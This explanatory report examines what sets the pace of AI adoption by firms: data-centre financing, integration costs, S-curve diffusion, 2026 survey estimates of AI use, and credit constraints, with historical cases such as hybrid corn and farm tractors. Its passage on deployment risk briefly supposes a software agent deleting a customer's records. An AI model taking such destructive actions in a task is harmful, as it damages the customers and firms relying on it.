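# How finance, investment cycles and integration costs set the pace of AI adoption

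## Two kinds of AI investment and how the spread of a technology is measured

AI adoption is the process by which firms and other organisations start to use artificial intelligence and come to rely on it. Its pace depends partly on what AI systems can do. It also depends on how much money companies can raise to build data centres, and how much ordinary firms can spare to fit AI into work they already do without it. In 2026 these two kinds of spending look badly mismatched. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine large cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Alibaba, will spend $957 billion on long-lived assets this year. Yet most firms report only light use of AI.

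In this report, builders are companies that pay for data centres, chips or the training of AI models, and adopters are firms that use AI in their own work. Some companies are both (Microsoft runs data centres, and its staff use AI), but the decision to spend money on building AI has little in common with the decision to spend money on using it.

A builder's spending is mostly capital expenditure (capex), or money spent on assets that last for years. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), cites a common rule of thumb that the building makes up a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment inside it three quarters. The builder spends this money before knowing whether enough customers will rent the capacity.

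An adopter's most visible cost is a subscription or metered charge. This is operating expenditure, a running cost like wages or rent, and the firm can usually cancel it. The harder part is complementary investment, the spending on data, software, training and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019) quotes the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" that such technologies require. Accountants book much of this work as ordinary running costs, even though the resulting skills and processes may last as long as a server. A firm can therefore invest heavily in AI while its accounts show very little investment.

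This division of labour is fairly new. Aldasoro and colleagues write that firms that used information technology did almost all the spending in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, whereas firms that produce it drive the current boom. A jump in IT investment in 1999 meant that ordinary companies had bought computers, but a jump in 2026 mostly means that builders expect ordinary companies to rent them, so it is poor evidence of adoption.

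### From finance to economic effect

A chain of steps connects the builder's decision to the adopter's, and both to the wider economy:

finance → computing capacity → AI capability → adoption → economic effect

A shortage of money can hold back every step, and so can other things.

Builders use finance to buy the chips, buildings and electrical equipment that provide computing capacity. A builder that cannot raise enough money builds less or builds later. Economists say a firm faces a financing constraint when it cannot fund a worthwhile investment, or when outside funding would cost it much more than using its own cash. Even builders with plenty of money may not get the capacity they want, because chipmakers cannot expand production quickly.

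Computing capacity becomes capability when developers use it to train and test models. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Tom Davidson, 2023) models this link using the amount of computation in the largest training runs and the quality of the algorithms. The post draws on Davidson's research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The amount of computation rises as developers spend more and hardware gets cheaper. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. Developers can buy computation directly, but improving algorithms takes researchers, who need salaries and some computing capacity for their experiments. In this model, freezing hardware spending would slow progress but not stop it.

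A more capable model gives a firm more reason to adopt AI, but the firm still has to pay for the complementary investment and may also have trouble financing it. A firm that is short of cash may put off the integration work for years even if it could easily afford the subscription.

Adopting AI raises output only as far as the rest of production can keep up. A house builder who gets instant, free architectural drawings still needs bricks and cranes. In the growth model behind Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises gross domestic product (GDP) only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. To raise it further, someone has to finance machines and buildings unrelated to data centres.

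Adoption also feeds back into investment, because adopters' payments are builders' revenue. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that the investment boom can last only if AI companies meet investors' high earnings expectations. AI developers also create a shorter feedback loop by using their own models for AI research. Better capability can then speed up the next gain in capability, even without outside customers.

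Integration matters so much to adoption because AI looks like a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gives the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) point out in *General Purpose Technologies* that most technologies have these features to some extent, so the difference is one of degree. Because a general-purpose technology isn't designed for a particular industry, each industry has to work out how to use it. Steady improvement also gives firms a reason to wait for a better or cheaper version. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that falling prices may have led firms to delay buying computers, though they admit that they do not know why computers spread more slowly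 than electricity had.

### The S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms and, within each firm, across its work. The share of potential users who have adopted a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. The classic example is hybrid corn seed, which yielded 15 to 20 percent more than the older kind and which American farmers began to plant on a large scale in the 1930s. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, summarized its adoption in each region with three numbers: the date when it took hold, the speed at which it spread and its final share of the corn acreage.

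The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

share = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here t is the time in years, t0 is the moment when the share reaches one half, k sets the speed, and e is the constant 2.718. Rearranged, the formula becomes

ln(share/(1 - share)) = k(t - t0)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a given firm has adopted, and it rises by k every year. It goes from about -2.2 at a share of 10%, where the odds are 1 to 9, to about +2.2 at 90%, where they are 9 to 1. That is a rise of 4.4, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years.

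If k = 0.5 and half of all firms have adopted by year 10, the share of adopters is below 1% in year 0 and about 5% in year 4. It passes 10% after about 5.6 years and reaches 90% about 8.8 years later. The slopes in Griliches's corn data are on the same scale as k. A slope of 1.00 means that a region went from 12% to 88% adoption in four years, and a slope of 0.5 means that it took eight.

This simple version assumes that everyone eventually adopts, which is often not the case. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt came from hybrid seed, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent, because the seed was not profitable on poor land. Multiplying the formula by a ceiling allows for this, but the ceiling is very hard to detect in early data. Suppose a second technology has the same k as the example above, a ceiling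 of 40% and a slightly earlier midpoint, just after year 8. In year 4 its share is 4.4%, compared with 4.7% for the first technology, a difference too small for any survey of firms to pick up reliably. By year 14 its share is 38%, compared with 88% for the first.

The three numbers also depend on different people. Stokey (2021) explains in *Technology diffusion* that suppliers largely determined the starting date for hybrid corn, while farmers determined the speed and the ceiling. Breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each growing region, and they went first to the places where they expected the largest profit. Parts of Iowa passed 10% in 1936 and parts of Alabama only after 1948, largely because good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s. AI is loosely similar in that builders largely decide when a usable product exists for a given kind of work, and adopters decide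 how fast and how far it spreads.

Some technologies spread much faster than others. Stokey also summarises a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who followed twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The time it took for half of the larger firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and slower when it cost more relative to their assets.

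*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reviews several explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. In one, firms learn about a technology from those that already use it, so news travels slowly while users are few. In another, firms differ in what they would gain or pay. As the price falls or the quality improves, the technology becomes worthwhile for a few firms, then for the large group in the middle, then for the rest. In a third, firms copy each other once a few pioneers have settled on a choice. All of these can produce much the same curve, so a good logistic fit does not show whether the remaining firms don't know about the technology or find it too expensive. Cheaper credit will do little for firms that don't know about it.

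Another problem with forecasting from the curve is that its formula makes adoption depend only on time. Griliches later wrote that he had never been entirely happy with this and had also tried a model in which adoption responded to profitability as the seed improved and its price fell. Anyone who extends a logistic curve for AI into the 2030s assumes, usually without saying so, that prices, quality and credit will keep changing in the way that produced the curve so far.

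### Share of firms and depth of use

The share of firms that use a technology is a crude measure of its spread. Comin and Mestieri observe that traditional statistics count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. These statistics omit depth of use, which is how much of an adopter's work relies on the technology. Total use is the share of firms multiplied by depth. If half of all firms use AI, and each uses it for a tenth of its work, then AI has a part in about 5% of all work, assuming the firms are of similar size. If depth tripled, total use would also triple, but the headline adoption rate would stay the same.

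Farmers adopted hybrid corn this way. Almost none of them planted only hybrid seed in the first year. They tried it on a small part of their land and planted more once they trusted it.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that technologies did not typically follow an S-curve when measured by how much they were used. It covered about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries, and for most of them it counted the amount of use, such as card payments per person, where older studies would have counted people with a card. The share of people with a card cannot exceed 100%, but the number of payments has no such limit, and a household with one car can buy another. A logistic S-curve is therefore a reasonable model for the share of firms that use AI but a poor one for the amount of AI they use, which could keep growing long after the share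 has flattened.

Depth of use seems to matter a great deal for a technology's economic effect. Comin and Mestieri's *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* attributes around 40% of the variation in income per head between countries to differences in how intensively they use technologies. In a later paper, *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (2014), the same economists studied 25 technologies over two centuries. The lag between a technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones shrank over that period, but the gap in how widely they eventually used it grew. The figures depend on the economists' growth models, and findings about countries may not hold for firms. Still, they suggest that knowing when a technology arrived is not enough to judge its economic effect.

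### Takeoff speed and deployment risk

People who forecast the long-run course of AI argue about takeoff speed. They use the term to mean either how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability (the capability sense) or how quickly it goes from noticeably affecting the economy to transforming it (the economic sense).

To measure how fast capability advances, the *Takeoff speeds report* mainly uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson counts a task as readily automatable only if the necessary changes to software and workflow would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year once it made them a priority. This measure of capability therefore includes an assumption about integration costs, although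 it doesn't depend on whether any firm actually makes the changes.

Davidson measures the speed of takeoff in the economic sense by how long annual world GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He also cites a test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

AI's economic effect can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capability. Regulation, caution and integration work can spread the effect over decades after capability has risen quickly. In 2023 Davidson guessed, without much confidence, that the rise in capability would take about three years and the move from 20% to more than 95% of tasks in actual use about ten, provided that the systems did what people intended. The economic effect can also speed up more sharply than capability if firms adopt more capable systems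 with less delay, or simply because of arithmetic. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth stays below 5% for the first two years and reaches 24% in the sixth, although the AI part has grown at the same rate throughout.

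Deployment risk is the chance of harm from AI systems that organisations have put to work, such as a lending model that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants or a software agent that deletes a customer's records. It tends to grow as more organisations adopt AI, use it more extensively and give it more authority, so slow adoption can limit or postpone it. Other dangers arise as soon as a capable system exists, because its developer can use it internally and someone else can steal it. Low adoption offers little protection against these dangers, and GDP is a poor warning sign because, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, economic effects may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

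## How far AI has spread among firms by late 2026

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI run from about 25% to nearly 90%. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American employers every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. Ramp, which handles card payments for businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives its latest figure. Two other surveys asked senior managers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues used the European Central Bank's regular survey of firms for *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*. The highest figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich,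 2026) compares with the Census and Ramp data.

| Measurement | Who | When | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, tabulated by Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp index, from Kharazian | Ramp's US business customers | October 2026 | Any payment for an AI product that month | 56.8% |
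| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| Ferrando and colleagues | 5,067 firms in 12 euro-area countries | December 2025 | Any use, including pilot projects | About 70% |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | 1,719 people in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

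### The Census series and its breaks

The Census figures are the best guide to American firms as a whole, but they are not one continuous series, because the Bureau changed its question, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

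*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the question's old wording. The share started at 17.3% under the new wording. Most of that jump came from the change in the question, so a chart that joins the two lines overstates the growth in AI use.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, this time because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name has made little visible difference so far. The reading was 24.6% just before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%.

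Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. The share was between 21% and 24% among firms with fewer than 50 employees. Firms with one to four people were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nineteen.

### Why 25% and 70% can both be right

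*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper from the Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. That figure gives a five-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because the firms that used AI were larger on average.

The European survey already gives bigger firms more weight. It also defines use more broadly, counting firms whose use is "very infrequent" or experimental. Managers at 33% of all firms chose that option, while 31% chose moderate use and 7% significant use. Leaving out the experimental group cuts the European figure from about 70% to 38%, compared with 32% in America for the same winter. The original gap of more than 50 points is now about six, although the two figures still cover different continents.

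Reported adoption rates probably also depend on who answers the survey. Most respondents in *Firm Data on AI* were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers, and more than two thirds of them used AI in a typical week. An executive who uses AI is unlikely to report that the firm doesn't. McKinsey's respondents lean towards big companies, with 36% working at organisations that take in more than $1 billion a year.

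Ramp's index has a different bias. It covers more than 85,000 businesses, but they are Ramp customers, not a random sample. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the September reading of 55.9% as more than half of all businesses, but the figure applies only to Ramp's customers. The index can overstate adoption because it counts any firm that makes one payment in the month, even if nobody opens the product. It can also understate adoption because it misses free tools and AI features built into other software.

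Employees report more AI use than their employers do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimates that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, and that about 41% of workers used generative AI (chatbots and other tools that produce text, images or code) for their jobs. Weighting firms by employment raises their share to 32%, which is still below the workers' share. If 32% of employees work for firms that report using AI and 41% use it themselves, at least 9% must be using it in firms that reported no use. This minimum is rough because the surveys don't cover quite the same people or period. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, suggest this happens because chatbots are free or cheap and need no technical skill, so staff can start without waiting for the firm.

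### Depth of use

These shares count light and heavy users equally. The best estimate of total use comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the surveys that Bick, Blandin and Deming began. In August 2026, 40.5% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, and they used it during 5.3% of all work hours. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that the average user spent about 13% of working time with it, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week.

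Workers estimate that AI saves 2.1% of all work hours, or about 5% of each user's hours, compared with 5.4% per user in late 2024. On these figures, nearly all the extra time saved since 2024 has come from more people using AI rather than from each user saving more, even though the models became far more capable. Recent adopters may use AI less heavily than early adopters did, which would hide some growth in early adopters' time savings. The savings are also workers' own guesses.

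These surveys are noisy. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the tracker's May readings as 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of hours, both higher than in August. It is hard to believe that one user in ten gave up AI over the summer. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, although that poll included use at home.

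In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured the depth of AI use by task. They showed each worker ten tasks central to their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they did with AI. They call AI use "widespread but shallow" because it appears in a great many tasks and occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. AI use varies a lot among people doing nearly the same job, so the nature of the work can't be the only thing holding back those who don't use it.

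In surveys of euro-area firms, 87% of those with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with about 60% of those with fewer than ten, but the share reporting significant use is 7% to 8% in every size class. Significant use varies much more by industry, with 28% of firms in information technology and research reporting it, compared with 4% in construction. Managers decide for themselves what counts as "significant", so these figures are better for comparing groups than for measuring hours of use.

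In a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, which Tabarrok summarises, 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it. About 15% had trained staff, another 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Among firms using generative AI, 85% used it to write and edit documents and email, the most common use, while only 13% used it for coding. A tenth of firms using AI reported that it did a task an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share reporting that AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

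Spending is even more uneven. In October 2026 the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200, more than 600 times as much. This 1% is a few hundred firms, mostly in technology, finance and technical services and backed by venture capital. Kharazian calculates that they provide 80% of the money that Ramp's customers pay to OpenAI and Anthropic, with tens of thousands of lighter users providing the rest. But spending is an imperfect measure of how deeply firms use AI, because the average price of a given amount of AI text fell 21% in a single month.

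Even firms that use AI heavily mostly have people operating it. If autonomous agents were doing much of the work, use would continue through the weekend. But Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly business use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions.

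The British government has begun to track how deeply firms use AI as well. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April, in the second round of a study begun in 2025. It covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what the business spends on it, and treats intensive adopters as a separate group.

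Use this shallow is likely to have small effects. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% reported no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. These findings are consistent with workers' reports of saving time, because a gain of 2% spread over several years is easy to miss among the other things that affect a firm's sales, and employees may not use every saved hour to produce more. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

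### Fitting a curve to the Census data

The 24 Census readings from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026 all use the same question, so they can be fitted with a logistic curve like the one in the previous section. If every firm eventually adopts AI, the best fit has a k of about 0.5, the same speed as in that section's worked example. The old series rose from 3.7% to 10% in about two years, which also implies a k of roughly 0.5. The broader question raised the measured adoption rate without much changing the estimated speed of adoption.

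If we assume that only 40% of firms will ever adopt AI, the best fit has k of about 0.8. Over the 11 months of data, the two curves are never more than 0.2 percentage points apart, while the readings typically differ from both by 0.4 or 0.5 of a point. But in October 2028 the first curve reaches 46% and the second 35%, and in October 2030 they reach 70% and 39%. This series therefore can't show whether AI will spread to most American firms.

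The readings are weak evidence against a low ceiling on adoption. An adoption curve with a ceiling of 40% is steepest at 20%, which firms passed in May 2026, and should flatten from there. Instead, the readings rose faster, by 2.2 points in the first 24 weeks and 5.1 points in the next 22.

Earlier signs that AI adoption had stopped growing proved misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use among large companies appeared to be falling. Two months later Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that its index was stuck at 45%. The index had reached 56.8% by October 2026, although part of the rise may reflect a change of method that Ramp made in June. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* then overstated the speed of adoption, describing the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". At October's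 pace of one point a month, Ramp's own customers would need more than three and a half years to get there.

Firms' forecasts of their AI use six months ahead have been fairly accurate and have improved. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reported by TechInformed, found that in 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% did. More recent forecasts have been too low. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, in surveys that ended in early May. By the start of November, the share using AI was 25%.

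The executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75% over three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* summarises a later round in seven countries, in which a net 4% of firms expected to take up AI for the first time. If they are right, most further growth under this broad definition of AI use will come from firms that already use AI using it more. But nobody has yet been able to check a three-year forecast of this kind, and the firms can't know what AI products will be able to do in 2029.

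Some firms invest less in AI partly because they don't realise how many others have already invested. In an experiment within the European survey, Ferrando and colleagues found that firms underestimated the share of similar companies that had invested in AI by about 18 percentage points on average. Researchers told a random half of the firms the true figure, and those firms then planned to devote nearly two percentage points more of their total investment to AI than the rest. This fits the explanations of the S-curve in which firms learn from and copy each other.

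### The comparison with the computer and the internet

Among individual workers, generative AI spread at first about as fast as the computer had, and then faster. To compare them, Bick and colleagues closely copied the questions that the US government's household survey had asked about computers since 1984. They measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* uses August 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM released its PC; April 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic; and November 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

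In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release. Generative AI's lead was clearer when use outside work was included. Nearly 40% of adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), compared with 20% for both the internet after two years and the personal computer after three. The *GenAI Adoption Tracker* now estimates that AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took, which implies that computers took roughly ten years.

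The starting dates are debatable, since offices had computers before 1981 and many firms used machine learning before 2022. A bigger problem for the comparison is that someone had to buy the computers, while a quarter of workers can use a chatbot without their employers spending anything. The same share of users may therefore represent a much smaller commitment to AI. The 1984 survey also recorded only whether people used a computer, not for how many hours, so it has no figure comparable to AI's 5.3% of working time.

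## How cash and credit affect when a firm adopts AI

A firm that rebuilds part of its business around AI pays most of the cost before it sees any benefit. It can use its own cash, borrow, or sell shares to investors. Some of these sources of money cost more than others, and for some firms, whether an AI project is worth doing now depends on which one they use.

### Why outside money costs more

When a firm spends its own cash on AI, it gives up the return that money could have earned elsewhere, which economists count as a cost. Outside money usually costs more, mainly because a lender knows less than the firm does about whether the project will work. A bank can't easily judge whether a company's records are good enough for the software or whether the staff will use it, so it sets one interest rate for many applicants who look alike.

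Suppose a bank needs to earn 5% on one-year loans and expects one borrower in ten to default. If it recovers nothing from the defaulters, it has to charge everyone 16.7%, since 0.9 × 1.167 = 1.05. A firm that is certain to repay also pays 16.7%, because the bank can't tell it apart from the others. If every borrower instead pledges equipment that the bank could sell for 80% of the loan, the bank needs to charge only 7.8%. The firm that is certain to repay then pays much less, because the bank loses less on each default.

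When a bank raises its interest rate, firms with safe but modest projects drop out first, which leaves a riskier group of applicants and increases the bank's losses. Beyond some rate, the bank does better to turn applicants away than to charge more, and a firm it refuses can't get the loan by offering to pay a higher rate.

A bank can repossess a delivery van if a borrower defaults, but AI integration leaves it very little to sell. A reorganised billing department can't be repossessed, trained staff can resign, and software written around one company's records has few other buyers. A small firm that borrows for such a project will therefore usually have to pledge something else, and the owner may be putting a house at risk. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms*, which covers American businesses with fewer than 500 employees, 59% of firms with debt had secured it with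 a personal guarantee from an owner and 51% with business assets.

A firm that puts its own cash into an AI project needs to borrow less, and it can borrow the rest more cheaply because it has more to lose if the project fails. Lenders take that as some protection against risks they can't see.

### What the cost of money does to an AI project

Take a firm that would spend $1 million on integration today and save $300,000 a year in years 2 to 7, after paying its AI supplier. To compare later savings with today's cost, the firm divides each year's saving by (1 + r) once for every year it has to wait, where r is its annual cost of funds:

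value = -$1,000,000 + $300,000/(1 + r)^2 + ... + $300,000/(1 + r)^7

The project is worth about $284,000 to a firm that can fund it at 8%, but about -$169,000 to one that funds it at 20%, even though the software, staff and savings are identical. It breaks even at a cost of funds of about 14.6%, so it is worth doing only for firms that can fund it at a lower rate.

Small changes in interest rates matter much less. A rise from 8% to 9% reduces the project's value by about $49,000, and the project is still well worth doing. On these numbers, a one-point rise in central bank rates would stop only projects that were already marginal, but a firm that lost access to bank credit and had to use much more expensive financing would cancel a good one.

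Now suppose the firm can delay adoption, rather than having to adopt now or never. Suppose also that the cost of integration falls by 15% a year, perhaps because suppliers build better tools for connecting AI to existing systems, and that the savings last six years whenever the firm starts. The table gives the value today of starting at different times.

| Start | Integration cost | Value at 8% | Value at 20% |
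|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000,000 | +$284,000 | -$169,000 |
| After 1 year | $850,000 | +$402,000 | -$16,000 |
| After 2 years | $722,500 | +$482,000 | +$76,000 |
| After 5 years | $443,700 | +$572,000 | +$156,000 |
| After 8 years | $272,500 | +$547,000 | +$130,000 |

Even the firm that can borrow cheaply gains about $118,000 by waiting a year. Both firms do best if they wait five years, so their inaction until then would not show which one could get a loan. Delay is therefore weak evidence that a firm lacks credit, especially when the technology is improving quickly.

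This result assumes that the savings last six years whenever the firm starts. If they instead stop after year 7, perhaps because the firm plans to replace the whole system then, waiting a year lowers the value at 8% from $284,000 to $240,000, so the firm should start at once. It should also start sooner if it would learn something valuable from early use or if rivals would take its customers while it waits.

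### Telling constrained firms from patient ones

In 1988 the economists Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen proposed a way to detect financing constraints in company accounts. If a firm can borrow freely at a fair price, its investment should depend on how good its projects are, not on how much cash came in that year. So they tested whether investment rose and fell with cash flow, after accounting for the firm's prospects, measured by its stock-market value relative to its assets. The link was strongest among firms that paid low dividends, as one would expect if those firms needed to keep their earnings. They interpreted this sensitivity to cash flow as a sign of constraint.

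Cash flow is an imperfect test of whether firms lack credit because it also reflects their prospects. A law firm that has a very good year may spend more on AI because it now expects more work, even though it could have borrowed the money earlier. Stock-market value is a poor measure of such expectations, and most firms are not publicly traded.

Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales raised a more damaging objection in 1997. They went back to the 49 low-dividend firms in the original sample and used annual reports and other records to judge how easily each could have raised money. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the firms that looked least constrained. Kaplan and Zingales also argued that, in theory, investment need not become steadily more sensitive to cash flow as firms become more constrained. A cautious company with unused credit may still prefer to spend only what it earns. A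 company in serious trouble may give every extra dollar to its creditors.

Given this objection, a chart of AI spending rising with profits would be weak evidence of financial constraints, though they may still be common. Better evidence comes from events that change a firm's access to money without changing the merits of the investment.

### Solar plants and a rule about coal

*Money and Power* (Blonz, Howes and Weill, 2025), a preliminary draft by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, uses confidential data on individual bank loans to study two such events. In 2015 a Supreme Court decision left in force a rule that made American coal plants install filters called scrubbers, switch to gas or close. The rule did not apply to solar plants, but many power companies owned both, and some suddenly had to find money for their coal plants.

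The economists compared companies that had a lot of coal capacity without scrubbers (the exposed companies) with companies that had little or none. Bank lending for the exposed companies' solar projects fell by 33% relative to the others, and the interest rate on it rose by 0.88 percentage points. The banks didn't rate these solar loans as more likely to default. The exposed companies kept their coal and gas loans on much the same terms by pledging more assets, which left them with less to pledge for other loans. Over the next five years, they added roughly 400 megawatts less solar capacity than the other companies, although that estimate is less certain than the ones for loans.

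The second event made money easier to get. Before 2022, a solar developer could use federal tax credits directly only if it owed enough tax. Small developers usually didn't, so they relied on costly financial arrangements that left them with about 85 cents on the dollar for one of the credits. The Inflation Reduction Act let them sell the credits outright. Interest rates on small developers' loans then fell by 0.61 percentage points relative to large developers' loans, which closed nearly all of the earlier gap. Small developers also began taking shorter loans, which tend to have lower rates, so better access to cash may not explain the whole fall.

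A solar plant can take more than a decade to repay its cost, which makes it very sensitive to interest rates. The AI project in the example is less sensitive, since a rise of 0.88 percentage points would take only about $44,000 off its value. However, a lender can seize and sell a solar plant but not a retrained workforce, so being refused credit outright is probably a larger problem for AI projects than higher rates.

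The coal rule is the more useful of the two cases because it shows that trouble in one part of a business can hold back a sound investment in another. A retailer whose import costs jump might postpone its AI project even though AI would be just as useful as before. Cost pressure of this kind is common at present, with more than four in ten firms in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey naming the cost of tariffs as a financial challenge.

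### Did farmers lack credit for tractors?

The American farm tractor is the best-studied case of a technology that may have spread slowly because buyers lacked credit. About 4% of farms had one in 1920 and 80% in 1960. In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, Clarke (1991) calculated that tractors saved enough money over horses that nearly twice as many Corn Belt farmers should have bought one in the 1920s as did. The share with a tractor then rose from 25% to 40% during the Great Depression.

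In *Regulation and the Revolution in United States Farm Productivity*, Clarke blames financial barriers for the delay in adopting tractors. She describes families who needed large sums when prices were unstable and credit was unattractive. Horses ate feed grown on the farm, whereas a tractor required cash for fuel and loan payments. A farmer who bought one could lose everything if the price of corn then collapsed.

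The New Deal helped farmers borrow at lower rates and for longer. *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture* (Clarke, 1992) reports that farmers in the 1920s typically paid around 6% interest, and only one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years. In the 1930s, federal land banks offered mortgages at 3.5% to 4% for 30 to 40 years, and federally sponsored associations improved the terms of short-term loans. Most private lenders eventually cut their rates and lengthened their loans to compete. After the Second World War, half of all farm mortgages ran for more than ten years.

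Other things changed besides credit. The same government put a floor under crop prices and paid farmers to leave land idle, which gave them more cash and made debt less risky. Tractors also got better. Early models could do only part of the work on a corn farm, but by the 1930s a general-purpose tractor could replace all of a farm's horses and mules (Gross, 2017, *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*).

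*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, explains the whole S-curve of tractor adoption from 1910 to 1960 without assuming that farmers had trouble borrowing. In its model, farmers can rent tractors, horses and land freely, and they choose the cheapest mix each year. The model uses actual prices, wages and interest rates, along with an estimate of tractor quality based on the features and prices of nearly every model sold between 1919 and 1955. It reproduced the slow start and the rapid spread after 1940. Tractors saved labour, which was cheap until farm wages doubled in the 1940s.

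The model also includes the worked example's reason for waiting. When buyers expect better tractors soon, this year's tractor will lose value quickly, so its owner has to charge a higher rent to cover the loss. Using a tractor therefore costs more today, even for a farmer with plenty of cash.

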